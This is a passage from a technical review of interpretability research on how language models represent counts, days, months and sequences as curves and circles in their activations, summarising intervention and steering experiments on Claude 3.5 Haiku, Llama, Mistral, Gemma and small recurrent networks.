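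A linear probe can predict the count accurately, here with an R² of 0.985, even if the counts lie on a curve. It only needs a direction along which the representation advances steadily, regardless of how the representation varies at right angles to that direction. On a spiral staircase, for example, height alone gives the number of steps climbed. If the counts lay on a line, a single principal component would have held nearly all the variance. Comparing the accuracy of different probes doesn't settle the matter either way, because their errors are similar. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 means a typical error of about five characters, and a more flexible set of 150 probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of five.

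Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace containing it from an early layer, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to affect whether the model broke the line.

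### Lining up two curves

At each newline token, the model computes the width of the text and represents it on a second curve. To compute how much room is left, attention heads compare a count at the current token with a width at an earlier one. For each earlier token, a head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier token's vector by another, then takes the dot product of the results. The higher the dot product, the more the head copies from the earlier token.

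Suppose that both curves were simple circles, with count i at angle ωi and width k at angle ωk. If the head's matrices also rotate the counts by an angle ωε, the score is

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The rotation and dot product perform a subtraction, because their result is highest when the count is ε characters short of the width, whatever the width is. If ε is 5, for example, a count of 45 matches a width of 50 and a count of 75 matches a width of 80.

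Haiku's curves are more complicated than circles, but some of its heads, called "boundary heads", work this way. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for counts and widths. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After one boundary head applied its matrices, the similarity reached almost 1, and each count's direction aligned best with that of a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

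One boundary head can't show exactly how much room is left on the line, because its output is similar for different amounts. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets. The output of one varies most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and the output of the other between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but their sum is a curve with evenly spaced points in two dimensions, which hold 92% of the variance. Changing the position in this plane changed whether Haiku predicted a newline, as changing the representation of the count also did.

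### Why one dimension is not enough

If the count and width were single numbers, the head's matrices and biases could only scale and shift them. The score would essentially be their product, which rises as either number grows. A count of 45 in a line of 50 would give a score of 2,250, and a count of 70 in a line of 80 would give 5,600, even though the second line has more room left. No threshold on this score could detect the end of a line at every width.

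This argument applies to comparisons inside an attention head. A model could instead copy the width to the current token and subtract the count there, which would need only one dimension. But it would still be hard to keep 150 counts apart on a line. If neighbouring counts must be some distance δ apart to be distinguishable despite noise, the vectors for 1 and 150 must be 149δ apart. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length between layers, which removes much of the difference between a long vector and a very long one. After rescaling, a straight line covers at most 180° of angle, so neighbouring counts are on average at most about 1.2° apart. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep the counts further apart without needing very long vectors.

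The opposite extreme, a separate perpendicular direction for each of the 150 numbers, would use up 150 dimensions. It would also handle small errors badly, because the vector for 42 would be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the vector for 140.

### Why the curve ripples

Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those for nearby counts and at right angles to all the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but in a few dimensions the best approximation has ripples.

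To see why, imagine the counts arranged around a closed loop, so that the similarity of two counts depends only on the angle between them. The ideal similarity is a narrow peak, and a narrow peak is a sum of many cosine waves. Each wave needs two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, so five dimensions have room for a constant and the two slowest waves. If all the waves have equal weight, the similarity of two counts at an angle θ is

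(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

It falls from 1 at 0° to zero at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, and climbs back to 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the similarities between Haiku's counts. They call this ringing, and it appears as ripples on a plot of the curve.

The waves in this construction are Fourier features, and using only one of them gives a plain circle. Fourier waves captured at most 10% less of the variance of Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible.

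Ripples alone do not show that a model calculates with the curve, because Gurnee and colleagues also produced them by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled the rest. A boundary head can apply the same offset at every count only if a linear map slides the whole curve along itself. Most rippled curves, including the simulated ones, have no such map, but Haiku's curve and curves built from Fourier waves do.

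### Building the count

Many attention heads together produce the curve. Each relevant head in the first layer attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens so far times four characters, the typical length of a token, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch at different points in the line of text. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

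The mechanism also suggests that inserting text that draws the heads' attention away from the newline would disrupt the count. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect. A few seriously disrupted the prediction, and most of those were code symbols or delimiters. Strings that diverted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the mechanism was inferred from other data.

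### A flat decision

About 90% of the way through its layers, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word as curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Both curves bend only moderately, perhaps because the model needs to distinguish only small numbers at that point. Because the subspaces barely overlap, adding the two vectors preserves both quantities, and a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

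Gurnee and colleagues fitted the plane to average activations and tested it on real text. It predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random position where a newline belonged scored higher than a random position where one did not. Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word. The plane probably doesn't fully explain how the model predicts newlines, since words can consist of several tokens and they did not work out how the model handles such words.

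### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that curves replace dictionary features. The ten features and the curve each describe the count completely, apart from the features' reconstruction error. The curve also fits coauthor Olah's definition of a linear representation, because the vector's direction gives the count and its length indicates the level of confidence in the estimate.

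The calculation looks more complicated when described in terms of features than in terms of curves. In terms of features, a boundary head is a table of interactions between count features and width features, which would have 100 entries with ten features of each kind. In terms of curves, the head performs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax". The feature description is accurate, but it breaks a simple operation into many pieces. Each count feature has a clear meaning, but none of them shows the subtraction, which the boundary heads' weights perform.

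The geometric description also has limitations. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for. They found these quantities using dictionary features, and could draw the curves only because they knew the quantities were counts. For the steps that deal with the meaning of the text, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, they relied on features alone. The study therefore provides strong evidence for curves as a way to calculate with numbers, but much less evidence about other kinds of thinking.

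### The curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents to 150 characters and tested several families of models:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² of a linear probe for the count | Variance in three principal components |
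|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 78.8% |

All the models except GPT-2 have a smooth curve, but it needs only about three dimensions instead of six, and it is clearest in layers 3 to 18 instead of the first two. Size does not explain which models can do the task, since Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. The two Pythia models represent the count about equally well, but the smaller one predicts far fewer newlines, so representing the count is not enough to do the task well.

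In the stronger models, the curve makes one turn about every 155 characters, which is close to the width of the text. This is weak evidence for rotation, because the slowest wave in any smooth set of similarities would also complete about one cycle over the range of counts. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so its results show that the curve exists but not what the models do with it.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B. Three principal components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the model's average activations for each count. Deleting those three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors at every width tested, while deleting three random dimensions had little effect.

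Todd and colleagues then trained the model to move its counts closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where the newlines belonged. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the newlines lowered the error further, to 4.6, but hardly changed the fit to a helix, which went from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73. When they copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. The model therefore depends on these three dimensions, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the activations rather than from a cleaner curve within them. They found the same pattern with Fourier features in questions about months.

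The mechanism also seems to extend beyond line breaks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a group of components in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that estimates how many tokens remain before a target, for example when the model has to write a sentence of exactly twelve words. These components have the same geometric pattern as the line-breaking mechanism, and the model reuses them across various tasks, including some where it must infer the target length from context.

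### How the curve forms

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) tracks a counting curve as it forms in a small transformer trained to break lines of synthetic text at a fixed width. The network learned the task fairly suddenly, and the curve emerged at the same time. Early in training, deleting the subspace that would later hold the count had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same deletion made newline predictions less and less likely. This links the curve to the ability more closely than a single test on a finished model could. But because the width was fixed, the network did not need to infer it from earlier lines, so the experiment provides less evidence about how models learn to line up two curves.

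Nanda and colleagues found that their network for modular addition developed a circular algorithm before it became accurate on new pairs. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the algorithm over the next 8,000. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low during that time and jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

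Chaudhari describes the transition in line breaking as an escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat but curves downwards in some direction. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards in some direction. Starting the network with smaller weights delayed the transition.

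## Where the weekday and month circles come from, and whether models use them

In Chaudhari's small transformer, the counting curve appeared at the same time as the ability to break lines, so the task probably produced the curve. The weekday and month circles may have a simpler origin. Nearby months tend to appear in the same passages, and this alone is enough to arrange their vectors in a circle, even in a model that never calculates with months. If so, a circle is mainly evidence about the training text, and researchers need separate evidence that a model computes with it. Four studies have looked for that evidence in language models, and their results seem to conflict.

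### How word counts produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives every word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. Training approximately makes the dot product of the two vectors equal to

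Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero when two words meet as often as chance predicts, and positive when they meet more often.

The best word vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that M only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of the word vectors is one eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. A model with a limited number of dimensions keeps the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues.

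Now suppose that the value of M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. If the months have numbers from 0 to 11 and C(d) is the value at an interval of d months, each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Such a matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves:

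Σₖ C(j − k) cos(2πnk/12) = λₙ cos(2πnj/12), where λₙ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12)

The sine terms cancel because the value for two months d apart is the same in either direction. The cosine and sine waves with the same n have the same eigenvalue, so they are equal in size and together place month k at angle 2πnk/12 on a circle.

The form of C determines which circle is largest. On Wikipedia, C falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. If it halved with every month, the eigenvalues would be 1.98 for the wave that completes one cycle a year, 0.98 for two cycles and 0.61 for three. Plotted on the two largest components, the months would then form a plain circle in calendar order. The two-cycle wave rises and falls twice a year, which would bend the circle into a saddle shape. This may be the bend that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B.

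Years do not wrap around, so the same calculation predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and found the predicted curves for both months and years. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them that the symmetry breaks down. These kinks are easier to explain if the curve comes from the text than if it exists for doing arithmetic with dates.

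The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, also fit the predictions. In the fixed embeddings, "May" lies away from the other months because the word has another meaning, so the researchers left it out when they looked for the plane of the circle. Unlike the fixed embeddings, Gemma can use context to identify the word as the month, and its month circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

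The circle in a table of word vectors can't be there to support a calculation, because the table doesn't do any. A language model would therefore probably have a circle even if the model didn't use it to calculate, but this doesn't prove that the circle goes unused.

### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together. They set every value of M between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as expected by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

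The rest of the vocabulary supplies the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not restore it. The mathematics also predicts this, because the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries of the matrix. In a large vocabulary, the deletion therefore barely disturbs the waves.

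This complicates the test Prieto and colleagues proposed for telling the two kinds of geometry apart, which checks whether the features in a shape occur together. In the edited statistics, no two months are correlated, but other words still cause them to form a circle. A researcher who checked only the months would wrongly conclude that the model had learned calendar position as a quantity. Checking only the features in the shape is safe in a small network whose training data contain nothing else, like the one that learned a map of US cities, but for ordinary text the test has to cover the whole vocabulary.

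### When the circle disappears

Prieto and colleagues also show how correlations affect superposition. They trained an autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Overlap between features can be useful here, whereas the standard account of superposition treats it as noise. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if their directions overlap, each word provides some evidence for the other. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only input word, but in 81% of the real passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction.

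With 1,000 dimensions, this network also arranged the months in a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they accompany. As the researchers gave it more dimensions, the directions for the months moved towards right angles to each other and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order at higher dimensions than the months did. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, mostly in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and each in its own perpendicular direction when it had twelve.

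Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, favours the circle. The squared weights add up to only m when all d features are projected onto m shared dimensions, compared with about d when each feature is given a direction of length one.

Adding dimensions doesn't remove the circle from word embeddings, because their dot products still have to match M. The autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, which it can do perfectly with perpendicular directions if it has enough dimensions. A language model has thousands of dimensions but also a huge number of features to fit into them, so it is unclear whether it is more like the word embeddings or the autoencoder.

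### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation beyond months to any group of symmetries. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the words that leaves their co-occurrence statistics unchanged, such as shifting every month forward by one. The matrices that describe a group's symmetries can be broken into basic building blocks called irreducible representations, which for the months are the waves. The paper proves that the coordinates of the word vectors are always entries of these blocks, and that the text affects only which of them are large.

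They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing a piece moves every chord by the same interval, and inverting it exchanges major and minor. If neither operation changes how often chords appear together, the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. The statistics were close to symmetric, and the predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, or 0.91 in ChordBERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing chords. The match was weaker for stars and other objects in the night sky, where the symmetries are the rotations of a sphere. Embeddings from four astronomy books had an average similarity of 0.55, and five of seven large language models showed the expected pattern.

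Networks trained to carry out a group's operation, such as addition modulo 113, learn the same building blocks. The same shapes can therefore appear in a network that needs them for a calculation and in one that has only learned the statistics of its data. A plot of the activations does not show which kind of network it came from.

### Replacing a point on the circle

Interventions are a better test of whether models use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month questions, such as "Four months from January is".

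| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the weekday questions and 12 of the month questions right, so GPT-2 cannot do either task. But GPT-2 has both circles, so having a circle is evidently not enough for a model to calculate with days or months.

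In the two models that can do the tasks, the researchers intervened on the activation at the token that names the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the five largest principal components to a perfect circle. They then moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

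The plane found by clustering dictionary directions worked nearly as well as the fitted circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer led the old one by 2.01 in the model's raw output scores with the clustered plane, and by 2.58 with the fitted circle. The clustered plane also transferred better from layer 8 to layer 6, where it still gave a lead of 2.32 and the fitted plane gave none.

These experiments show that the circle encodes the starting day and that later layers use this encoding. They don't show that the model adds two days by rotating the circle. A model could treat the seven points as separate labels and look up the answer, and replacing one label with another would change its output in the same way.

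Engels and colleagues also moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral to points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius, and found that the angle encoded the day. This result is consistent with a circular variable, but also with seven separate labels. If each day has its own direction in the plane and the model picks the day whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, the plane divides into seven wedges and only the angle determines the day.

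### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied similar questions in Llama 3.1 8B, but intervened at the last token in layer 28 of 32. By then the model has worked out the answer, so the circle represents the answer rather than the starting day. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

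Along the curve, the model's preferred answer changed in calendar order, from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths the model put more probability on unrelated words than on any one day. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal output distributions. The distance between a steered distribution p and a distribution q on that curve is

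−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. Adding up the distances to the nearest point on the curve gave 0.34 for weekdays when steering along the curve and 0.93 when steering in a straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09.

They also ran the experiment backwards, starting from a straight line and adjusting the path until the outputs moved along the natural curve. The path bent towards the curve of activations and fitted it with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

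The comparison between the two kinds of steering is not quite fair, because steering along the curve replaced only 64 principal components of the activation, whereas steering in a straight line replaced all of it. This difference may explain some of the extra damage from straight-line steering. The calendar order is also partly built in. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it would be surprising if the model did not name those days at those points. Only the stretches between the days could show a continuous representation.

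Still, the result agrees with the finding in *The Shape of Beliefs* that steering along a curve distorts a model's predictions less than steering in a straight line.

### Adding in tens

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives the most direct account of the calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on ordinary sums. They found that, to get the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. If it were rotating a circle of twelve, it would go straight from August to February.

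The researchers found where the model does the addition by learning small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add, and the answer changed as expected more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could swap the result. All four tasks followed this pattern, although they trained the subspaces separately for each one.

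To find out how the model represented the result, they copied it from one task to another. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying the result for six months after August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers into sums gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high as correct, and never made the model name a month.

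In the transfers, Llama also gave different numbers for sums that lead to the same month. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both mean March. On a circle with period 12, both are at 90°, so a model that rotated such a circle could not distinguish them. On a circle with period 10, 3 is at 108° and 15 is at 180°.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. On month questions that add no more than one full cycle, it was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors were on questions that pass the end of the year, such as two months after December. On a circle, going from December to February is no harder than going from March to May. When the model gave the wrong month, transferring its result into an addition problem still produced the correct total in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to the right month.

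The addition itself uses circles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found Fourier features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, similar to those Kantamneni and Tegmark had found for numbers. Shifting the angles on these circles also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get this effect, so the circles may not contain all of the information that later layers use.

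Most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group writes its part of the sum onto the circle with that period.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two numbers in GPT-J, but the neurons in Llama give a good idea of how it works. Adding angles requires multiplication, and each neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting value from one reading and the number to add from the other. In one of them, one reading is active for hours that are multiples of 5, and the other is active for numbers that leave a remainder of 1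 when divided by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. Two neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even, and switching them off shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

Feucht and colleagues studied only addition questions in one model, Llama. They did not test how it counts backwards or finds the interval between two months. The mechanism does explain why models that can add months fail at plain questions such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, which had seemed odd. The models have a general method for adding and a separate way to convert the total to a month.

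### Seven spokes

A circle could still represent time continuously, even if the model adds in another way. Engels and colleagues gave some evidence for this. They plotted activations from layer 30 of Mistral 7B and found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* repeats this test with clock times, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts went in the same direction, but no time of day moved the activation by more than 6.3°. Neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart, so if the angle tracked time evenly, midnight should be halfway between two days, about 26° from either. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

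The model does represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction that separates late from early, but does not run along the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

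When a sentence left the day uncertain between two options, activations also mostly stayed on the lines from the centre of the circle to each day, which the paper calls spokes, and did not cross the arc between them. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke as the two days became more equally likely, then outwards along the other's.

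The model also responds unevenly to steps along the ring. When the researchers moved the layer 2 activation for the day around the ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Later activations were 3.7 times as sensitive to small steps along the ring between days as at them. This ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B, but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. When the researchers measured sensitivity to small changes in every direction, the ratio in Llama was only 1.12.

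Some of this may reflect the model's tendency to output the names of days. Excluding those names from the output made the seven peaks smaller but did not remove them. Researchers also have not established that low sensitivity reliably indicates naturally occurring activations. The results for time of day and uncertainty are stronger evidence, because researchers tested specific things that the gaps could represent and found them elsewhere.

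In 16-token excerpts from web pages that ended in the name of a day, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, seven separate clusters remained, so ordinary text did not fill the gaps between the days.

Some words do fall in the gaps between days or months, though hours do not seem to. In the dictionary for Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "weekend" activates a region between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" one between December and January. The web excerpts could not have revealed this because they all ended in the name of a day. The statistical account predicts it, since words for a season or a part of the week should end up near the days and months they accompany.

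Weekdays are also an unusually hard case in which to find a continuous representation, because there are only seven of them and text rarely refers to anything in between. Wurgaft and colleagues tested a continuous quantity, the position of a car driving up a hill, in a small network that predicts the next frame of a simple video. Steering along the curve of positions moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a jump. The seven weekday spokes are therefore a poor guide to curves for position, or for colour, which *Spokes, not a Ring* leaves for later work.

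### Different layers, different variables

The four experiments look less contradictory when they are in the order in which a model processes a question.

| Study | Model | Token and layer | What the activation represents there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spokes, not a Ring* | Llama 3.1 8B | Name of the day, layer 2 | The day in the prompt | Steering round the ring changes the output in seven steps |
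| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Name of the day or month, early layers | The starting day or month | Moving the point on the circle changes the answer |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Last token, layer 18 | The sum, as an ordinary number | 28 neurons add on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Last token, layer 28 | The answer | Steering along the curve changes the output in calendar order |

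*Spokes, not a Ring* checked the two ends of this sequence, using the weekday questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the name of the day in layer 2 changed the output in steps, while steering the last token in layer 28 changed it smoothly. So both groups were right about the layer they studied. Few layers follow layer 28, so a small change in the activation there passes almost directly into the output scores. A change in layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can exaggerate some differences and suppress others. A smooth response near the output is therefore weak evidence that the representation is continuous in earlier layers.

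The same check shows when the information moves from the name of the day to the last token. Steering the name of the day gave the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never did by layer 22. Steering the last token didn't work until layer 18, and its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. This agrees with the layers where Engels and colleagues saw the model copy the day, and with the addition in layer 18.

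The interventions by Engels and colleagues are also compatible with addition in tens. Moving the point for August to the position for September changes the month used in the calculation, so a later layer would add 9 instead of 8. But when the plane of the circle is the only source of information about the month, as in those interventions, the layers in between must use a nonlinear step to convert the month to a number. A linear reading of a flat circle of twelve months rises and falls only once a year, so it cannot peak at both May and October, months 5 and 10, as a neuron with period 5 must. Nobody has traced the nonlinear step, and the two studies used different versions of Llama, so this explanation remains an inference.

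Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of months or weekdays at the last token, and found one reliably only from layers 22 to 25 onwards. The model does the addition in layer 18, so the circle that Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28 appears after the addition.

The main disagreement is about whether points between the days on the circle represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues took the shifts for "early" and "late" as a sign that they do, but later tests are strong evidence against this, at least in Llama.

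### From a shape to its use

A circle in the activations is not evidence that a model calculates with it. GPT-2 has the circles but fails the task, and word embeddings have them without doing any task. Nor can we infer the arithmetic from the number of points on the circle. Llama 3.1 8B does not use addition modulo 12 for months, even though it represents the twelve months in a circle.

If moving the point on the circle changes the model's answer, that supports the more modest conclusion that the model reads the day or month from that plane. This conclusion has held up, and it is useful in practice because people can change which day a model is reasoning about by moving the point in that plane. To show that the model rotates the circle, researchers would need an experiment in which rotation and other explanations predict different results. The sums of 3 and 15 provide one, and the results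 don't match what rotation of the month circle predicts.

Even if a model inherits a circle from word statistics in its training data, it could still learn to calculate with it. Karkada and colleagues themselves think that representations matter because models exploit their geometry. Llama does compute with circles when it adds months, though not with the circles that gave researchers the idea. The evidence for this includes individual neurons, the periods they respond to and the planes they write to.

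The sceptical view also does not easily explain the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This curve represents the number of characters since the last newline, which is not a word in the text, so word co-occurrence is unlikely to produce it.

Llama might still use the month circle to turn a total of 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this step, where it makes most of its mistakes. The circle of answers appears at the last token a few layers after the sum, which is where the total has to wrap round to the start of the year.

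## Codes that no linear subspace captures

The weekday circle, the number helix and the counting curve each lie in a small linear subspace, so researchers can change the day, number or count by replacing the part of the activation in the corresponding subspace. A code is nonlinear in a stronger sense if no such subspace exists. The clearest known example is the onion representation, which Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. Researchers have not agreed on how to recognise such a code in a large model.

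### Repeating a sequence from memory

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector, the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues trained one type of recurrent network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. When the network starts repeating, the hidden state is its only record of the sequence. From then on, the network also receives each token it produces as its next input.

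A GRU updates its hidden state h at each step t by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜuₜ

Here uₜ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and zₜ has one gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A gate near 1 overwrites its coordinate, and a gate near 0 preserves it.

Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with exactly those tokens changed. The replacement failed in the smaller networks, so they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and then a different magnitude for each position.

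| Units | Accuracy on the task | Swapping a subspace per position | Swapping a subspace per pair | Changing a token at its own magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The idea of magnitudes came from the behavior of the gates. In the largest network, individual gates close sharply at different positions, so different coordinates store different tokens. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, so the network writes each new token with a smaller magnitude than the one before.

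### Writing and peeling off two tokens

Suppose a network has two dimensions and four symbols, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). It stores the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The sequence BA then becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 1)

To read the vector (0.1, 1), the network takes its dot product with each symbol's vector. B scores 1, A scores 0.1 and the other two score below zero, so the network outputs B. It then receives B as input and subtracts (0, 1), which leaves (0.1, 0). Now A has the highest score, so the network outputs A. The name "onion" comes from this peeling of layers.

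We can change the second token from A to C by adding 0.1 × (C − A), which is (−0.2, 0). The state becomes (−0.1, 1), which the network decodes as BC. Csordás and colleagues intervened this way, using a learned vector for each symbol and a learned scale for each position. When they removed the learned decay of the scale from one position to the next, accuracy in the 64-unit networks fell from 87% to 21%.

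No direction in this code represents the second token alone. The first coordinate is 0.1 for BA and 0.9 for AC, so a higher value does not mean that the second token is A. The code also violates Olah's scaling condition, because making a faint A ten times stronger turns it into an A in a different position.

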